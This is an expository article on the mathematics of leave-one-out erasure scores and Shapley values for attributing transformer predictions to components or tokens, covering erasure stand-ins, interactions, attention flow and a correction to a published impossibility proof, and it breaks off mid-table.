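# Leave-one-out erasure scores and Shapley values: when they agree, why they differ, and what redundancy hides

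## How the two scores are defined

Interpretability researchers, who study how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs, use leave-one-out scores and Shapley values to measure how much one part of a network, or one piece of its input, matters to a prediction. To get a leave-one-out score, they disable the part, leave everything else running and record how far the model's output falls. The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how a group should divide what its members earn together. It averages the part's effect over every combination of other parts that could be running. The two scores often differ for the same part of the same model. For instance, a part with a perfect backup has a leave-one-out score of zero but can have a large Shapley value.

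### Units and erasure

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. Its layers add to these vectors one after another. A neuron computes one number, called its activation, from a token's vector, then multiplies a fixed vector by that number and adds the result to the token's vector. An attention head carries information between tokens. It takes a weighted average of values computed from several tokens and adds the result to the current token's vector. The model uses the final vector to compute a raw score, called a logit, for each possible next token. A higher logit means a higher probability.

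A model's components all add to the same vectors, so one can write a logit as a sum of signed contributions. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) ranks components by their terms in that sum. The sum treats every activation as fixed, but removing a neuron in layer 3 changes the inputs and outputs of the components from layer 4 upward. Sometimes those changes partly compensate for the removal, which researchers call self-repair. To measure the whole effect of removing a component, one has to remove it and run the model again.

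This intervention is called erasure, or ablation. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied it to dimensions of word vectors, to hidden neurons and to whole words. They set the item to zero, ran the trained model and computed the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct answer. Some scores were negative, which means the model did better without the item. For example, one film review labelled very positive contained the phrase "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". Erasing "bonehead" improved the prediction, giving the word a score of −0.82.

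Li and colleagues found that dimension 31 of GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, had by far the highest score on almost every task. When they removed it and retrained the network, dimension 26 became dominant instead. When they removed both and retrained, performance did not drop. The high score therefore measured how much one trained network relied on dimension 31 for information it could have learned to get from other dimensions.

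The unit of analysis can be anything one can erase this way, such as a token, a neuron, an attention head, a layer, or a group of these always erased together.

### What goes in the unit's place

A transformer has no "off" value for a component's output, so erasing a unit means replacing its output with a stand-in. The three common methods are zero erasure, which uses zero; mean erasure, which uses the unit's average output over some set of inputs; and resample erasure, which uses the unit's output on a different, randomly chosen input. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, state that the stand-in must be statistically independent of the current input, so that it carries no information about that input. All three methods meet this requirement.

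The choice of replacement value can change the score a great deal. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average over prompts and its deviation from that average on the current prompt. Zero erasure removes both, while mean erasure removes only the deviation. A head with the same output on every prompt therefore scores exactly zero under mean erasure, even if the model would fail without that output. Zero erasure has a problem too, since *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. How much the choice matters depends on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) erased the units most involved in grammar and compared the accuracy lost under zero and mean erasure. The losses correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models,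 whose mean activations are close to zero, but at 0.541 in GPT-2, whose mean activations often are not.

Li and Janson attribute the problem to two effects that both contribute to the measured loss. The first is deletion, in which the model loses the information the unit carried. The second, which they call spoofing, occurs when the stand-in inserts wrong information, so that the model processes the prompt as if it were a different one or receives a combination of signals that never occurred in training. To keep spoofing small, they search for the constant stand-in that does the least harm on average. They tested this on GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model, using sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other and the model has to supply the recipient's name. For the median component, the loss with the best constant was 11.1% of the loss with zero, 33.0% of the loss with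 the mean and 17.7% of the loss with a resampled value. Most of the loss measured with the usual stand-ins on this task therefore comes from spoofing, so a large score is weaker evidence of a unit's importance than it looks.

### Payoff, damage and the leave-one-out score

Let $N$ be the full set of $n$ units and $S$ any subset of it. The payoff $v(S)$ is the model's output measure when only the units in $S$ are intact and stand-ins replace all the others. The researcher chooses the measure, and a common choice is the logit difference. For a prompt in which Mary and John go to a store and the model must predict whom Mary gives an apple to, this is the logit of the correct answer, "John", minus the logit of "Mary". The measure is usually nonzero even with every unit erased, so one subtracts that value from every payoff to make $v(\emptyset)=0$. A graded measure is better than a count of right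 and wrong answers. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) note in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* that if the payoff is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise, removing one unit can only show it to be critical or irrelevant.

The damage from erasing a set of units $M$ is the payoff that the intact model loses:

$$\delta(M) = v(N) - v(N\setminus M).$$

Game theorists call this function the dual of the game $v$, as does *Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025).

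A unit's marginal contribution to a set $S$ that does not contain it is the change in payoff when it joins, $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$. The leave-one-out score, or LOO, is the marginal contribution to the set of all the other units, which is the same thing as the damage from erasing the unit alone:

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\}) = \delta(\{i\}).$$

A null player is a unit whose marginal contribution to every set is zero. This is a much stronger condition than a LOO score of zero, which only requires a zero marginal contribution to one set, the set of all other units. A given unit could join $2^{n-1}$ sets, or 512 when there are ten units.

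### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley was after the worth, to each player, of the prospect of having to play a game. Shapley (1953), in *A value for n-person games*, derived an answer from a short list of axioms. The resulting formula has a simple reading. Start with every unit erased and restore them one at a time in some order, crediting each unit with the change in payoff at the moment it comes back. Then average each unit's credit over all $n!$ possible orders:

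$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\left[v(P_i^R\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^R)\right].$$

Here $R$ runs over the orders and $P_i^R$ is the set of units that come before $i$ in the order $R$. Many orders put the same set $S$ before $i$, and grouping them gives each marginal contribution a weight of $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!/n!$. For each size of $S$, from 0 to $n-1$, these weights sum to $1/n$. Only one set has size $n-1$, the set of all the other units, so the LOO score has a weight of $1/n$ in the Shapley value, or about 0.7% with 144 units.

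A unit's Shapley value is the same whether one restores units to an empty model or erases them from an intact one. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) gives the general result that a game and its dual have the same Shapley values. This holds because reversing any order of restoring units gives an order of erasing them. In the reversed order, unit $i$ is erased once the units restored after it have gone, and the extra damage equals the payoff that $i$ added when it joined the units before it.

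The choice of stand-in for an erased unit affects Shapley values, probably more than it affects LOO scores. A LOO score needs only the intact model and a model with one unit missing, while a Shapley value also uses models with nearly everything missing. When Oskin erased a small set of components that carry a prediction, the prediction changed in 81% of cases with zero as the stand-in, 74% with the mean and 75% with resampled values. When Oskin kept only those components and erased the rest, the prediction survived in 33%, 5% and 3% of cases respectively. Zero did better in this second test for a reason unrelated to the components under study. Most of what the model writes pushes away from the predicted token, and zeroing the rest removes that opposition too.

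Four conditions uniquely determine the Shapley value, and *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (Czarnecki, Korniak and colleagues, 2026) states them formally. Efficiency requires the scores of all units to add up to $v(N)$. Symmetry requires two units to get the same score if they make the same marginal contribution to every set containing neither of them. Additivity requires that if one payoff is the sum of two others, each unit's score is the sum of its scores for those two. The last condition is that a null player, a unit that never changes the payoff, gets zero. Shapley himself used three axioms, and Sobolev's encyclopedia article *Shapley value* gives the original wording. The efficiency axiom in that version covers every set $T$ that determines the payoff by itself, meaning that the units outside $T$ never matter, and it requires the scores within $T$ to add up to $v(T)$.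 This includes the efficiency condition above, since $T$ can be $N$. It also implies the null-player condition, because removing a null player from $N$ leaves a set whose scores must add up to the same total, so the null player's score has to be zero.

Efficiency fixes the scale, because doubling every Shapley value would still satisfy the other three axioms. Il Idrissi and colleagues argue that for interpreting models it is the only standard axiom that really matters, because it ties the scores to the quantity under study. The others constrain how one summarizes the payoffs of the $2^n$ sets in $n$ numbers, and no summary can correct a badly chosen payoff. Anyone who uses the axioms to justify Shapley values still has to justify the output measure and the stand-in separately.

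### A worked example

Suppose there are two units, with payoffs $v(1)=2$, $v(2)=3$ and $v(1,2)=4$. The units might be two attention heads that raise the logit difference by 2 when only the first is intact, by 3 when only the second is, and by 4 when both are.

Erasing unit 1 leaves a payoff of 3, so its LOO score is $4-3=1$. Erasing unit 2 leaves 2, so its score is $4-2=2$. The scores add up to 3, although the model's payoff is 4. For the Shapley values there are two orders to average over:

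| Order of joining | Credit to unit 1 | Credit to unit 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2, then 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4 |

The total is 4 in each row because the credits in any order add up to the full payoff, which is also why Shapley values are efficient. The LOO scores leave out a payoff of 1 that either head can supply, because when one head is erased, the other still supplies it. Scoring each head by what it achieves alone, 2 and 3, would count that part twice and give a total of 5. The Shapley value counts it once and gives half to each head.

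### Interactions

That shared part is an interaction. For two units it is the damage from erasing both, minus the damage from erasing each alone:

$$I(1,2)=\delta(1,2)-\delta(1)-\delta(2)=4-1-2=1.$$

For larger sets the idea is the same: $I(T)$ is whatever part of the damage from erasing $T$ remains after subtracting the interactions of all its smaller subsets, with $I(\{i\})=\delta(\{i\})$ for a single unit. Written out by inclusion and exclusion,

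$$I(T)=\sum_{U\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|U|}\,\delta(U).$$

Interaction is positive when two units are redundant, so that erasing both does more damage than the sum of the separate damages, and negative when they are complementary, so that each unit needs the other. If two units produce a payoff of 0 alone and 4 together, erasing either one lowers the payoff by 4. The LOO scores then add up to 8, twice the payoff, and the interaction is $4-4-4=-4$. When each unit contributes the same amount whichever others are present, the payoff is additive and every interaction among two or more units is zero.

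Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2023), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, use essentially this quantity under the name of OR interaction. Their example is the sentence "This movie is boring and disappointing", in which either adjective is enough to signal a negative review, so that the effect disappears only when one masks both. (They split the payoff into an OR part and an AND part; $I(T)$ is what their OR formula gives when the whole payoff goes into the OR part.)

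Interactions also give a second route to the Shapley value. Any payoff is a sum of simple pieces, one for each set $T$, where the piece for $T$ is worth $I(T)$ as long as at least one member of $T$ is intact and nothing once all of them have gone. Within a piece the members of $T$ are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal scores. Everyone else is a null player and gets zero, and efficiency makes the scores total $I(T)$. Additivity then lets one add up the pieces:

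$$\phi_i=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{I(T)}{|T|}.$$

The term for $T=\{i\}$ is the LOO score, so in the example each head's Shapley value is its LOO score plus half the interaction, $1+0.5$ and $2+0.5$. In general, a unit's two scores agree exactly when its shares of its interactions with other units add up to zero.

The same formula shows that the choice of units affects the result. Suppose any one of three units can supply a payoff of 1. The only interaction is then among all three, and each unit gets a third. If a researcher treats units 1 and 2 as a single unit, only two units share the payoff, and the merged unit gets a half, less than the two thirds its members got separately. Zheng and colleagues call such a mismatch a conflict of attributions and argue that researchers should accept it, since there is no universally accepted way to divide an input into units.

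Much of the literature instead starts with no units present and measures what each set adds beyond its subsets. These interactions are called Harsanyi dividends, or Möbius interactions in *shapiq* (2024), a software library for computing them. For a pair, the dividend is $v(1,2)-v(1)-v(2)$, which in the example is $4-2-3=-1$, the opposite sign from $I$. *A Characterized Softmax for Distributing Standing Across Multiple Affiliations* (2026) follows this convention, with positive values for synergy and negative ones for redundancy. When there are other units, changing the sign is not enough to convert between the two conventions, because the dividend describes a pair with all other units erased and $I$ describes it with all of them intact. A pair can be redundant in one setting and complementary in the other. The sign also doesn't flip for every size of set, because with exactly three units,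 the two conventions give the same number for the interaction among all three. Czarnecki and colleagues show that sharing dividends equally among the members of each set leads to the same Shapley values, so the convention affects only how one reads the interactions.

### What each score costs

Computing a LOO score takes two forward passes (runs of the model on the input), one with the model intact and one with the unit erased. The intact run can be reused for every unit, so scoring $n$ units takes $n+1$ runs per input. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) gives the example of BERT, an early transformer with 144 attention heads, which needs 144 runs, each with a different head erased.

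Computing exact Shapley values for $n$ units requires the payoff of every subset, which takes up to $2^n$ evaluations. That is about a million for 20 units, which is feasible with a small model, but about $2\times10^{43}$ for BERT's 144 heads. Researchers therefore estimate Shapley values from a sample of subsets or orders. In *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe this as the standard approach.

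## Attention flow: a payoff for which the two scores agree

Estimating Shapley values requires sampling because a unit's marginal contribution usually depends on which other units are present. If the contribution is the same for every set, the Shapley value is an average of identical numbers and equals the LOO score, which is one of them. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky found such a case in attention flow, a way of measuring how much of a transformer's attention leads back to each input token.

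### Attention weights as pipes

An attention head takes an average using attention weights, which add up to 1. In the upper layers, a large weight is not a reliable sign that a token matters, as Abnar and Zuidema (2020) explain in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. The vector at each position in these layers mixes information from many tokens, so a weight on the fourth position is no longer a weight on the fourth word. In a six-layer transformer they trained to predict whether a missing verb is singular or plural, attention was almost uniform above layer 3.

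Abnar and Zuidema's remedy treats the model as a network of pipes. Each token at each layer is a node, with a pipe to every node it attends to in the layer below. A pipe's capacity is the attention weight averaged over the layer's heads. Since a head only adds to the token's existing vector, they halve all the attention weights and assign the other half of the capacity to a pipe to the same token in the layer below.

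One then picks a node at the top, such as the position used to produce the model's answer, and computes the maximum flow from there to an input token. This is the most fluid that can get through if no pipe exceeds its capacity and every node in between passes on exactly as much as it receives. A single route can carry no more than its narrowest pipe allows, and routes that run through the same pipe share its capacity.

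To check the result, Abnar and Zuidema replaced one token at a time with a placeholder for an unknown word and recorded the effect on the predicted probability of the correct answer, which amounts to a LOO score for each token. Across 2,000 test sentences, the rank correlation with these scores averaged 0.70 for attention flow from the final layer and 0.29 for the raw attention weights. Attention flow tracks the LOO scores for the prediction fairly well on this task, but it is a different quantity.

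### Proposition 2

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky take as their units the tokens at one layer. They run a maximum-flow algorithm once on the whole network, and the amount leaving token $i$ in the result is its outflow $f_i$. The payoff of a set $S$ is the flow that remains when one blocks every token of the layer outside $S$. No pipe connects two tokens of the same layer, and nobody recomputes the flow after a blockage, so blocking token $i$ removes $f_i$ and leaves the other outflows as they were. The payoff is therefore additive:

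$$v(S)=\sum_{i\in S} f_i.$$

If three tokens have outflows of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, restoring the first adds 0.5 regardless of which others are open. Its Shapley value, the average over all orders, is therefore 0.5. In general $\phi_i=f_i$, which is Proposition 2. That proposition covers only Shapley values, but the LOO score, $v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})$, is also $f_i$ here, although according to Proposition 3 of the same paper, LOO scores cannot be Shapley values outside a degenerate case.

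The units must come from a single layer because the same flow passes through every layer. With a total flow of 1, the outflows of the tokens in two layers would add up to 2, so the scores would no longer be efficient.

### Competition for capacity

Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, object that tokens without a direct connection can still affect each other, because they may share limited capacity elsewhere in the network. In their example, two tokens each have a pipe of capacity 0.5 to a third node, and that node's only other pipe also has capacity 0.5. Either token alone can send 0.5 through the third node, and both together can send no more than that. If one recomputes the maximum flow for each set of tokens, token 1 adds 0.5 when token 2 is absent and 0 when it is present.

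Computing the flow only once avoids this dependence, but the algorithm then has to divide 0.5 between the two tokens. Every division is a maximum flow, so it might send everything through token 1. Metzger and colleagues conclude that the scores may violate symmetry, since the tokens have identical places in the network. However, symmetry holds for the payoff in Proposition 2, under which a token with an outflow of 0.5 contributes more than one with an outflow of 0. The problem is that this difference in payoff comes from an arbitrary choice by the algorithm rather than from the model.

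Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, found that the ambiguity is common in practice. They built each network in two equivalent versions, one with every pipe reversed. The total flow was the same, but the individual flows differed for every sentence they tried. They argue that the 2021 scores are not well defined and so cannot be Shapley values. It would be more exact to say that the payoff is ambiguous, since each maximum flow defines its own payoff and its outflows are the correct Shapley values for that payoff. They solve this by adding a penalty that rises steeply as the flow in any pipe approaches zero or the pipe's capacity. Only one flow is then optimal, and in the two-token example it must treat both tokens alike.

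Metzger and colleagues instead compute a separate maximum flow for each token, as Abnar and Zuidema did, and define the payoff of a set as the sum of its members' flows. They rightly call the resulting correspondence with Shapley values trivial, because any list of numbers gives the Shapley values of the payoff that adds them up. Proposition 2 is trivial for the same reason, so it adds no support for the flow scores. In the example, the separate flows also add up to 1, twice what the network can carry.

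| Payoff for the two competing tokens | $v(1)$ | $v(2)$ | $v(1,2)$ | LOO scores | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One flow, all through token 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 |
| One flow, with a very small penalty | about 0.25 | about 0.25 | about 0.5 | about 0.25 each | about 0.25 each |
| Separate flows, added up | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |
| Flow recomputed for every set | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 each | 0.25 each |

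The two scores differ only for the payoff that recomputes the flow for every set of tokens, which is also the only payoff in the table that lets the tokens compete. Either token alone then produces the full payoff (an OR payoff), so removing just one leaves the payoff unchanged.

None of these payoffs is the model's prediction, either. Metzger and colleagues gave the sentence "John is a good killer" to RoBERTa, a language model fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of tweets, and it assigned a probability of 0.008 to a positive sentiment. Adding a smiling emoji at the end raised the probability to 0.585, but the emoji had a low attention flow, and "killer" still had the highest of any word. They found heads with a flow of 1.0 to the emoji only when they computed the flow for each head separately. Attention flow also leaves out the neurons, which process each token's vector between the attention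 steps. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest that if a token has zero flow in one layer and nonzero flow in the layer before, the model has already extracted all the token's information about the label. That would follow if the prediction depended on the flow alone, but a token with zero flow, which is a null player in the flow payoff, can still affect the prediction.

### The gap between the two scores

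For payoffs that are not additive by construction, one needs to know exactly how far apart the scores are. As the previous section showed, a unit's Shapley value is the sum of its equal shares of the interactions $I(T)$, and the term for the unit alone is its LOO score. Separating that term from the rest gives the identity

$$\phi_i=\mathrm{LOO}_i+\sum_{\substack{T\ni i\\ |T|\ge 2}}\frac{I(T)}{|T|}.$$

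If we treat the damage $\delta$ as a payoff, a unit's LOO score is the payoff of that unit alone. The Shapley value is the same for damages as for payoffs. Gilles and van den Brink (2025) call such a value self-dual in *Construction of Compromise Values for Cooperative Games*.

Dividends, the interactions measured with all other units erased, also account for the gap. A unit's LOO score is the sum of the full dividends of every set it belongs to, while its Shapley value includes only its equal share of each. The total of the LOO scores therefore counts a pair's dividend twice and a five-unit set's dividend five times.

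### When the scores agree

The scores agree for every unit exactly when the sum in the identity is zero for every unit. An additive payoff meets this condition because all its interactions are zero. With two units, only an additive payoff does, because the sum is $I(1,2)/2$ for both units and is zero only when $I(1,2)=0$, that is, when $v(1,2)=v(1)+v(2)$.

With three units, the terms can cancel. Suppose the units are interchangeable and the payoff is 0, 3, 4 or 6 when 0, 1, 2 or 3 of them are intact. The LOO score of each unit is $6-4=2$. The Shapley values are equal by symmetry and add up to 6 by efficiency, so each is also 2. Yet the payoff is not additive, since the first unit adds 3, the second adds 1 and the third adds 2.

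The interactions show how this happens. Erasing one unit does a damage of 2, erasing two does 3 and erasing all three does 6. Each pair therefore has an interaction of $3-2-2=-1$, and the interaction of all three is $6-3\cdot2-3\cdot(-1)=3$. Every unit belongs to two pairs and to the triple, which gives

$$\phi_i=2+2\cdot\frac{-1}{2}+\frac{3}{3}=2.$$

Any two units are complementary when the third is intact but redundant when it is erased. With the third erased, the two together produce 4, although their separate payoffs add up to 6.

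Subtracting 2 for each intact unit from this payoff leaves a remainder that is 1 when exactly one unit is intact and 0 otherwise. Both scores are zero for this remainder, so they still agree when any multiple of it is added to any additive payoff for three units. Solving the three equations shows that these are the only three-unit payoffs for which the scores agree, because the pairs must all have the same interaction, equal to minus one third of the triple's.

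In larger sets, the two scores can agree for many more non-additive payoffs. Ten units have 1,013 interactions, and agreement imposes only ten equations on them. Measured payoffs are still unlikely to satisfy those equations by chance, so exact agreement in an experiment would be good evidence of additivity, though not proof.

Shapley values add up to $v(N)$, so if the LOO scores have a different total, the two scores disagree for at least one unit and the payoff has interactions. Checking this takes only one run with the model intact, one with every unit erased, and one for each unit erased alone. A matching total doesn't show that the scores agree, however. Suppose a payoff of 1 requires at least one of units 1 and 2, and another 1 requires both unit 3 and unit 4. The LOO scores are 0, 0, 1 and 1, which add up to the full payoff of 2, but every Shapley value is one half.

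### Agreement in every subset

If the two scores agree on every set $S$ of units, not only on the full set, the payoff does have to be additive, meaning that $v(S)=\sum_{j\in S}v(\{j\})$ for every $S$. To score the members of $S$ alone, we keep all units outside $S$ erased and treat $v(S)$ as the full payoff.

The proof is by induction on the size of $S$. For a single unit the equation is trivially true. Now let $S$ have $k\ge2$ members, assume that the equation holds for all smaller sets, and write $A$ for $\sum_{j\in S}v(\{j\})$. Removing unit $i$ from $S$ leaves a smaller set, whose payoff by assumption is $A-v(\{i\})$. The LOO score of $i$ within $S$ is therefore $v(S)-A+v(\{i\})$, and adding up these scores over all $k$ members gives

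$$k\,v(S)-kA+A=k\,v(S)-(k-1)A.$$

The Shapley values within $S$ add up to $v(S)$. If the two scores agree, the totals must be equal, so $(k-1)\,v(S)=(k-1)\,A$ and hence $v(S)=A$.

The argument uses only the total of the Shapley values, so the two scores agree if the LOO scores add up to the payoff in every subset game. Checking the full set alone proves little. The 0-3-4-6 payoff fails the check once a unit is permanently erased. The remaining two units have payoffs of 0, 3 and 4, so each has a LOO score of 1 but a Shapley value of 2.

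### Shrinking and growing contributions

One can often tell which score is larger without computing any interactions. The LOO score is a unit's marginal contribution when all other units are present, and it is one of the contributions that the Shapley value averages. If a unit's marginal contribution never increases as more units join, the LOO score is the smallest of these contributions, so $\mathrm{LOO}_i\le\phi_i$. If it never decreases, the LOO score is the largest, so $\mathrm{LOO}_i\ge\phi_i$.

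Game theorists call a payoff convex or supermodular when contributions grow, and concave or submodular when they shrink. For the convex case, Gilles and van den Brink give the equivalent condition $v(S\cup T)+v(S\cap T)\ge v(S)+v(T)$ for all sets $S$ and $T$. They also note that the LOO score is sometimes called the "utopia" value in game theory, and that a well-known way of dividing payoffs uses it as an upper bound on what a player can receive. The LOO score is an upper bound on the Shapley value when contributions grow and a lower bound when they shrink.

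All four payoffs below are for three interchangeable units and have a total of 6, so every Shapley value is 2.

| Payoff with 0, 1, 2 and 3 units | Marginal contributions | LOO score | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 3, 5, 6 (shrinking) | 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 3, 6 (growing) | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 0, 2, 4, 6 (additive) | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0, 3, 4, 6 (neither) | 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 2 |

Erasing units one after another from an intact model shows the pattern in reverse. With payoffs of 0, 3, 5 and 6, the first erasure lowers the payoff by 1, the second by 2 and the last by 3. *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value* (2008) gives the general rule that the dual of a concave game is convex and vice versa.

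The payoff a unit achieves alone bounds its Shapley value on the other side. *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards* (2020) proves this for shrinking contributions: no contribution can exceed the one to the empty set, so $\phi_i\le v(\{i\})$. In the previous section's example with two attention heads, the first head has a LOO score of 1, a Shapley value of 1.5 and a payoff of 2 alone. For the second head, these values are 2, 2.5 and 3. With growing contributions, the order is reversed.

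The bounds extend to groups. According to *Variance Allocation and Shapley Value* (2016), the Shapley value of a supermodular payoff lies in the core, meaning that the members of every set together receive at least what the set can produce alone. This holds for the units that remain after erasing a group $M$, so the Shapley values in $M$ add up to at most $\delta(M)$. For a submodular payoff they add up to at least $\delta(M)$, so even the damage from erasing a whole group can understate the group's share.

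If contributions only shrink, or only grow, as sets get larger, the two scores agree for every unit only when the payoff is additive. The Shapley value is an average of a unit's contributions, and the leave-one-out score is the smallest or largest of them, so the two are equal only if the unit contributes the same amount to every set. Cancellation, as in the 0-3-4-6 example, therefore requires contributions that fall in some places and rise in others.

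The direction also determines how much we can conclude from a LOO score of zero. If contributions grow and a unit does no harm on its own, all its contributions lie between $v(\{i\})\ge0$ and zero, so the unit is a null player. If contributions shrink, we can conclude only that no contribution is negative, and the unit may still have a large Shapley value. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) considers the extreme case of a player who adds copies of itself that contribute nothing new. As the number of copies increases, their total LOO score goes to zero while their total Shapley value rises to what the original player could produce alone. If we copy the first attention head of the earlier example, each copy has a LOO score of zero once there are two. Their Shapley values add up to about 1.67 with two copies and 1.9 with nine, and the total approaches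 2 as the number of copies grows.

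## The 2021 impossibility proof and the null-player condition

In the paper that derives Shapley values from attention flow, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also argue that leave-one-out (LOO) scores are not Shapley values except in a degenerate case. They wanted to know whether LOO scores share the Shapley value's guarantees, such as a score of zero for a token that never affects the prediction. If they did, a score with those guarantees would take only two runs of the model. Their answer was no, but the proof contains an error, and LOO scores do share the zero-score guarantee.

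### Proposition 3

Proposition 3 covers every payoff in which some unit makes a nonzero marginal contribution to at least one set other than the set of all the other units. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky claim that for any such payoff, the LOO scores are not the Shapley values. They add that this assumption almost always holds in practice.

The proof divides the $n!$ orders of adding units according to whether unit $i$ comes last. It does so in $(n-1)!$ of them, a fraction $1/n$, and its contribution is then its LOO score. If $A$ is the part of the Shapley value that comes from all the other orders, then

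$$\phi_i = A + \frac{\mathrm{LOO}_i}{n}.$$

This is correct. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky then reason that $A$ is nonzero, because unit $i$ contributes to some smaller set, and that $\phi_i$ therefore cannot equal $\mathrm{LOO}_i$. But a nonzero $A$ shows only that $\phi_i$ differs from $\mathrm{LOO}_i/n$. For $\phi_i$ to equal $\mathrm{LOO}_i$ itself, $A$ has to supply the rest of the score:

$$A = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\mathrm{LOO}_i.$$

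The two scores agree only if the unit's average contribution when it doesn't come last equals its contribution when it does. If the LOO score is nonzero, this requires a nonzero $A$, so the proof is wrong to treat a nonzero $A$ as ruling out agreement.

The simplest counterexample has two units that each add 1 to the payoff whether or not the other is present. Unit 1 adds 1 to the empty set's payoff, so the assumption holds. $A$ and $\mathrm{LOO}_1/2$ are both ½, so their sum, the Shapley value, is 1, the same as the LOO score. Liu and colleagues note that for an additive payoff, every weighted average of a unit's marginal contributions equals its constant contribution.

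The attention-flow payoff from the same paper is another counterexample. Of the three tokens, the one with an outflow of 0.5 has an $A$ of ⅓ and an $\mathrm{LOO}_i/3$ of ⅙, which add up to 0.5.

The proof also has a smaller gap. A unit can contribute to smaller sets and still have $A=0$, because its contributions may cancel. In an example from the previous section, the payoff is 1 when exactly one of three units is intact and 0 otherwise. Each unit raises the payoff by 1 when added to the empty set and lowers it by 1 when added to either of the two single-unit sets, so $A=\tfrac13-\tfrac16-\tfrac16=0$. The LOO score is also zero, so the two scores agree.

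LOO scores and Shapley values can also differ in the case that Proposition 3 exempts. Suppose a unit can contribute only when all the others are present. The payoff is then some number $c$ when every unit is intact and zero otherwise. Every unit has $A=0$, a LOO score of $c$ and a Shapley value of $c/n$. With ten units, the LOO score is ten times the Shapley value, so the two agree only if $c=0$, which makes every unit a null player.

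For any list of scores, the payoff that gives each coalition the sum of its members' scores has those scores as its Shapley values. The proposition is therefore also false if read as saying that no payoff has the given LOO scores as its Shapley values.

The weaker claim that the two scores generally differ still holds, because measured payoffs will rarely meet the exact condition for agreement. So although the theorem is false, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky were right to warn against treating LOO scores as Shapley values.

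### Which conditions LOO scores meet

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky describe the Shapley value as the only score that satisfies the null-player, symmetry and additivity conditions, and mention efficiency separately as a further property. LOO scores satisfy all three conditions:

- **Null player.** A null player contributes nothing to any set, including the set of all the other units, so its LOO score is zero.
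- **Symmetry.** Suppose units $i$ and $j$ make the same contribution to every set containing neither. One such set is everything except $i$ and $j$. Adding either unit to it gives the same payoff, so $v(N\setminus\{j\})=v(N\setminus\{i\})$ and the two LOO scores are equal.
- **Additivity.** A LOO score is the difference between two payoffs, so if one payoff function is the sum of two others, its LOO scores are sums too.

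These conditions do not determine the score uniquely. If they did, LOO scores would equal Shapley values for every payoff, but the two attention heads from the first section have LOO scores of 1 and 2 and Shapley values of 1.5 and 2.5.

The mistake is older than the 2021 paper. *Data Shapley* (2019), which scores training examples by their effect on a model's performance, includes a proposition that the same three conditions determine the Shapley value up to a constant factor. *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* (2020) repeats the uniqueness claim without the factor and lists efficiency as an additional property. The two-head example disproves both versions, because no constant factor turns 1.5 and 2.5 into 1 and 2.

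Game theorists have found shorter lists of conditions that do determine the Shapley value, but these keep efficiency. *Game-theoretic Network Centrality* (Tarkowski, Michalak and colleagues, 2018) describes one by Young, who replaced the null-player and additivity conditions with strong monotonicity: a player who contributes at least as much to every set in one game as in another must score at least as high in the first game. Another, by Myerson, replaces everything except efficiency with balanced contributions. This condition requires that removing player $j$ change player $i$'s score by exactly as much as removing $i$ changes $j$'s (Kępczyński and Skibski, 2026, *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games*).

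### Semivalues

The three conditions leave a whole family of scores to choose from. A linear score (one that is additive and scales with the payoff) that gives null players zero must be a weighted sum of marginal contributions, according to *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* (2023). Symmetry then means that the weight of a set can depend only on its size. If the weights are also nonnegative and add up to 1, the score is a semivalue:

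$$\phi_i^{p}=\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}p_k\,m_i(k).$$

Here $m_i(k)$ is unit $i$'s average contribution to the sets of $k$ other units, and $p_k$ is the total weight on sets of that size. The Shapley value gives every size a weight of $1/n$. The LOO score puts all its weight on $k=n-1$, and *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) lists it as a semivalue for this reason. Putting all the weight on $k=0$ gives the payoff a unit achieves alone. The Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting power, weights every set equally, so the middle sizes, which have the most sets, get the most total weight.

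The table compares these scores for three units that produce a payoff of 6 together and nothing otherwise. Proposition 3 exempts this case.

| Semivalue | Weights on sets of 0, 1 and 2 other units | Score of each unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff alone | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Banzhaf value | ¼, ½, ¼ | 1.5 | 4.5 |
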